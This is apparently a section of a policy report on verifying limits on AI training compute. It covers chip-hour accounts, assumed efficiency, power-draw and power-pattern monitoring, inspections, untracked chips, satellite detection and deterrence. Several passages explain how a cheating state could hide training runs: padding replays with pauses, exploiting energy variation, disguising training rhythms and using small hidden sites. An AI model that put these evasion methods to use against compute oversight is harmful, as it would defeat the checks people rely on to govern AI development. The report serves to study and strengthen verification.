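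### A worked account

Suppose that the example cluster spends 85% of its 90 days on declared training. Work puzzles take about 5%, at the higher rate of 400 a week, and the prover can show that chips awaiting repair were idle for another 5%. The account in chip-hours is then:

21.6 million = 18.36 million + 1.08 million + 1.08 million + 1.08 million

The last figure is the unexplained remainder. If the chips used those hours for hidden training at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform:

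1.08 million × 3,600 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Whether the remainder matters depends on the limit set on computation in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed caps: one of 10²⁴ FLOP, one of 10²⁵ and two of 10²⁷. The remainder would be enough to exceed the lowest, which comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Reaching 10²⁵ would take the remainders of about seven such clusters over 90 days, or a hidden run of about 19 months on one cluster. Reaching 10²⁷ in 90 days would take about 650 clusters.

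In a data centre with 100,000 chips, leaving 5% of chip-hours unaccounted for would leave room for 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the chip-hours.

### How fast the declared work should have run

A 5% remainder is ambitious because the verifier has to know how long the declared work should have taken. Replay can confirm the operations in a training run, but the account is in chip-hours. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier converts between them as follows:

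chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

Efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90% of the chip's peak speed, depending on the program and the hardware. Around 50% is common for training.

In the original example, the cluster trained for all 90 days at 40% efficiency and performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator would have done better, some of those hours look unexplained:

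| Assumed efficiency | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | FLOP they could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6 million | 0 | 0 |
| 42% | 20.6 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 45% | 19.2 million | 2.4 million | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 17.3 million | 4.3 million | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 60% | 14.4 million | 7.2 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

A difference of two percentage points is enough to produce the 5% uncertainty. At 60%, an honest prover appears to have had time for a hidden run above the EU's reporting threshold.

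Two provers could declare this same run. One has a slow program and needs all 90 days. The other has a program that reaches 50% efficiency, so it needs only 72 days' worth of chip time and spends the other 18 on hidden training. Both declare the same operations and chip-hours. The verifier could time a replay, but the dishonest prover could submit a version of its program with unnecessary pauses.

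If a verifier assumes too low an efficiency, a faster prover has spare chip-hours it can use undetected, so Baker and colleagues recommend erring on the high side. An honest prover that runs less efficiently than the estimate will then appear to be hiding chip-hours. They suggest basing the estimate on what operators achieve in practice and offering slow provers technical help. A government may be reluctant to help a rival this way, since the rival could then train more on the same chips.

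Serving customers is harder to account for than training, because an operator may sacrifice efficiency to answer quickly. If the example cluster served customers at 10% efficiency and the verifier thought 20% was possible, half its chip-hours would be unexplained.

### What power use can show

The verifier could instead estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use and compare it with the declared number. Even an exact count could exceed an honestly declared number, because chips often repeat operations during training to avoid storing the results in memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An agreement could limit this repetition, but banning it would make training much less efficient.

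Power is also a poor guide to the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that on an A100, a 16-bit operation took about twice as much energy with some numbers as with others, and 8-bit operations could take even less. If the declared work takes less energy than the verifier has to allow for, the prover can use the difference for hidden work. In one test, declared work used about 22% of a GPU's capacity, and the GPU did hidden work equal to another 41% without using more energy than an honest run.

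The calculated worst case is 116% of capacity, which exceeds 100% because hidden 8-bit work runs faster than declared 16-bit work. It occurs when the declared work uses about 42% of the machine, close to the example cluster's 40%, because that level provides plenty of legitimate work to hide behind and leaves plenty of spare capacity. The calculation may overstate the danger because it assumes that each hidden operation uses only the resources of a multiplication by zero, which computes nothing useful.

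Further checks and assumptions reduce the limit to about 6%. The verifier would have to re-run the declared work on similar hardware and know the chips' clock speed, which no deployable method can yet measure independently. It would also have to assume that the hidden work resembled the language-model calculations in the experiments. If H100s behaved like A100s, 6% of the example cluster's capacity would still be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the 5% remainder.

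A power meter may be better at revealing what type of work is running. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication between chips, so a building's power draw rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second.

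The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but in only 13% of runs observed for a whole day. In small training experiments, it also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

This could help at a site that has declared only customer service, but it would help less at the example cluster, where the verifier would expect to see the rhythm of the declared run. Other machines with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm.

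### Inspectors, meters and switching chips off

For known sites, a verifier can also rely on physical checks that need no cryptography:

| Method | Cost | Delay | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Staff, travel and equipment | Could start at once if the owner agrees | Foreign inspectors enter the building |
| Meters for a whole building | A few standard electricity meters | Short for installation, but the analysis needs testing on real sites | The record of power use may reveal something about the work |
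| A power sensor for each chip | 10,000 devices for the example cluster | Longer, for development and installation | More detailed readings and possibly changes to the servers |
| Switching the chips off | About $43 million for the cluster's 90 days | None | Little information revealed, but the owner loses all use of the chips |

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could check a building's design during construction to ensure that it has no hidden rooms. These visits support the inventory that the account starts with, but counting chips does not show what they computed.

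A few meters can cover a whole building, but the verifier then has to subtract the power that cooling, networking and ordinary processors use, which introduces error. Measuring each chip avoids this error but needs far more equipment. The verifier can also check the meter readings against the heat that the cooling system removes. If the building gives off much more heat than its metered electricity could produce, it may have a hidden power cable or an unmetered generator.

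Switching chips off is the surest way to show that they are doing nothing. An idle chip still draws power, and the amount depends on what it was doing before. The A100 in the power experiments drew between 63 and 96 watts while idle. If each of the example cluster's 10,000 chips varied by the same 33 watts, the total variation would be about 330 kilowatts, enough to run more than 470 H100s at full power.

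Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other methods leave too much doubt, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. The $43 million in the table is based on the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues used in 2025. At the same rate, switching off a tenth of the cluster for 90 days would cost the owner about $4.3 million.

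### Chips that nobody declared

No challenge reaches a chip that the verifier does not know about, so its hours are missing from the account altogether.

There could be many such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred clusters the size of the example. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and Epoch AI had located the facilities for only about 15% of the total.

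*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. It argues that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace. Smuggling weakens this evidence, because the last recorded buyer may no longer have the chips. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking chips much as Shavit proposes, but until they are destroyed. If such a system covered every new chip, the search for hidden chips would mostly be for those sold before the agreement began.

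The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite imagery as an independent check on building permits and company statements. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts (enough for 10,000 H100s) if nobody is trying to hide them. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

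Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, although a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can look the same. A load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of a mid-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions.

A hidden site with 500 H100s would match the example cluster's 5% remainder. It would draw about half a megawatt, far below the size that satellites reliably detect. Reducing the remainder from 5% to 1% would therefore add little assurance if a state could easily hide 500 chips elsewhere.

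Harack and colleagues assume that it will become possible to split a training run among small sites with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover those sites too. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings for the same reason. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre, once found, may not reveal who uses it or how much.

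The people who work on a model may be a better source. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, credits 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft, which provided the infrastructure. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require employees to regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something. A state could respond by using a small, carefully vetted team, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the work.

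### Deterrence and false alarms

A verifier can deter a state that must keep its cheating secret without catching every violation. Cankaya explains that cheating is not worthwhile for such a state if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If the loss would be ten times the expected gain, a detection chance of just over 10% would be enough.

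Occasional checks can achieve this when a violation takes a long time. If each monthly check has a 10% chance of exposing a hidden training run, a year-long run has a 72% chance of being discovered. That figure assumes the checks are independent, but a trick that defeats one may defeat them all. Cankaya points out that a state could build a copy of the verification equipment and practise on it in secret. Using several kinds of evidence makes cheating harder, because the state has to defeat all of them every time.

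Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the power-meter method would wrongly flag an honest site about three times a day if it judged each five-minute interval separately. In simulation, judging a whole day at once lowers the rate to 0.1%. A verifier watching 200 honest sites would still get a false alarm about every five days.

Technical faults also cause false alarms. Cankaya warns that the checks will stop deterring anyone if provers can excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants tests before deployment to find the common causes of false alarms, and an investigation procedure that always ends in a clear finding of either a fault or deliberate cheating.

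Baker and colleagues outline how such a procedure might escalate. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It could then examine more records and chips at the suspicious site, and later ask for information that the prover would normally keep secret. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a prover could not split a large violation into small, excusable ones.

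An honest prover whose program runs slowly is especially difficult to clear of suspicion. A random fault is unlikely to recur in the same place, but a prover that runs at 40% efficiency when the verifier expects 50% will have unexplained hours in every account, so repeating the check will give the same result. The verifier could watch the program run and help the prover improve it, but would still have to decide whether the earlier slowness was genuine.

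In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips but would not show whether one had occurred. For the example cluster, the shutdown would cost an innocent owner about $480,000 a day in lost computing time.
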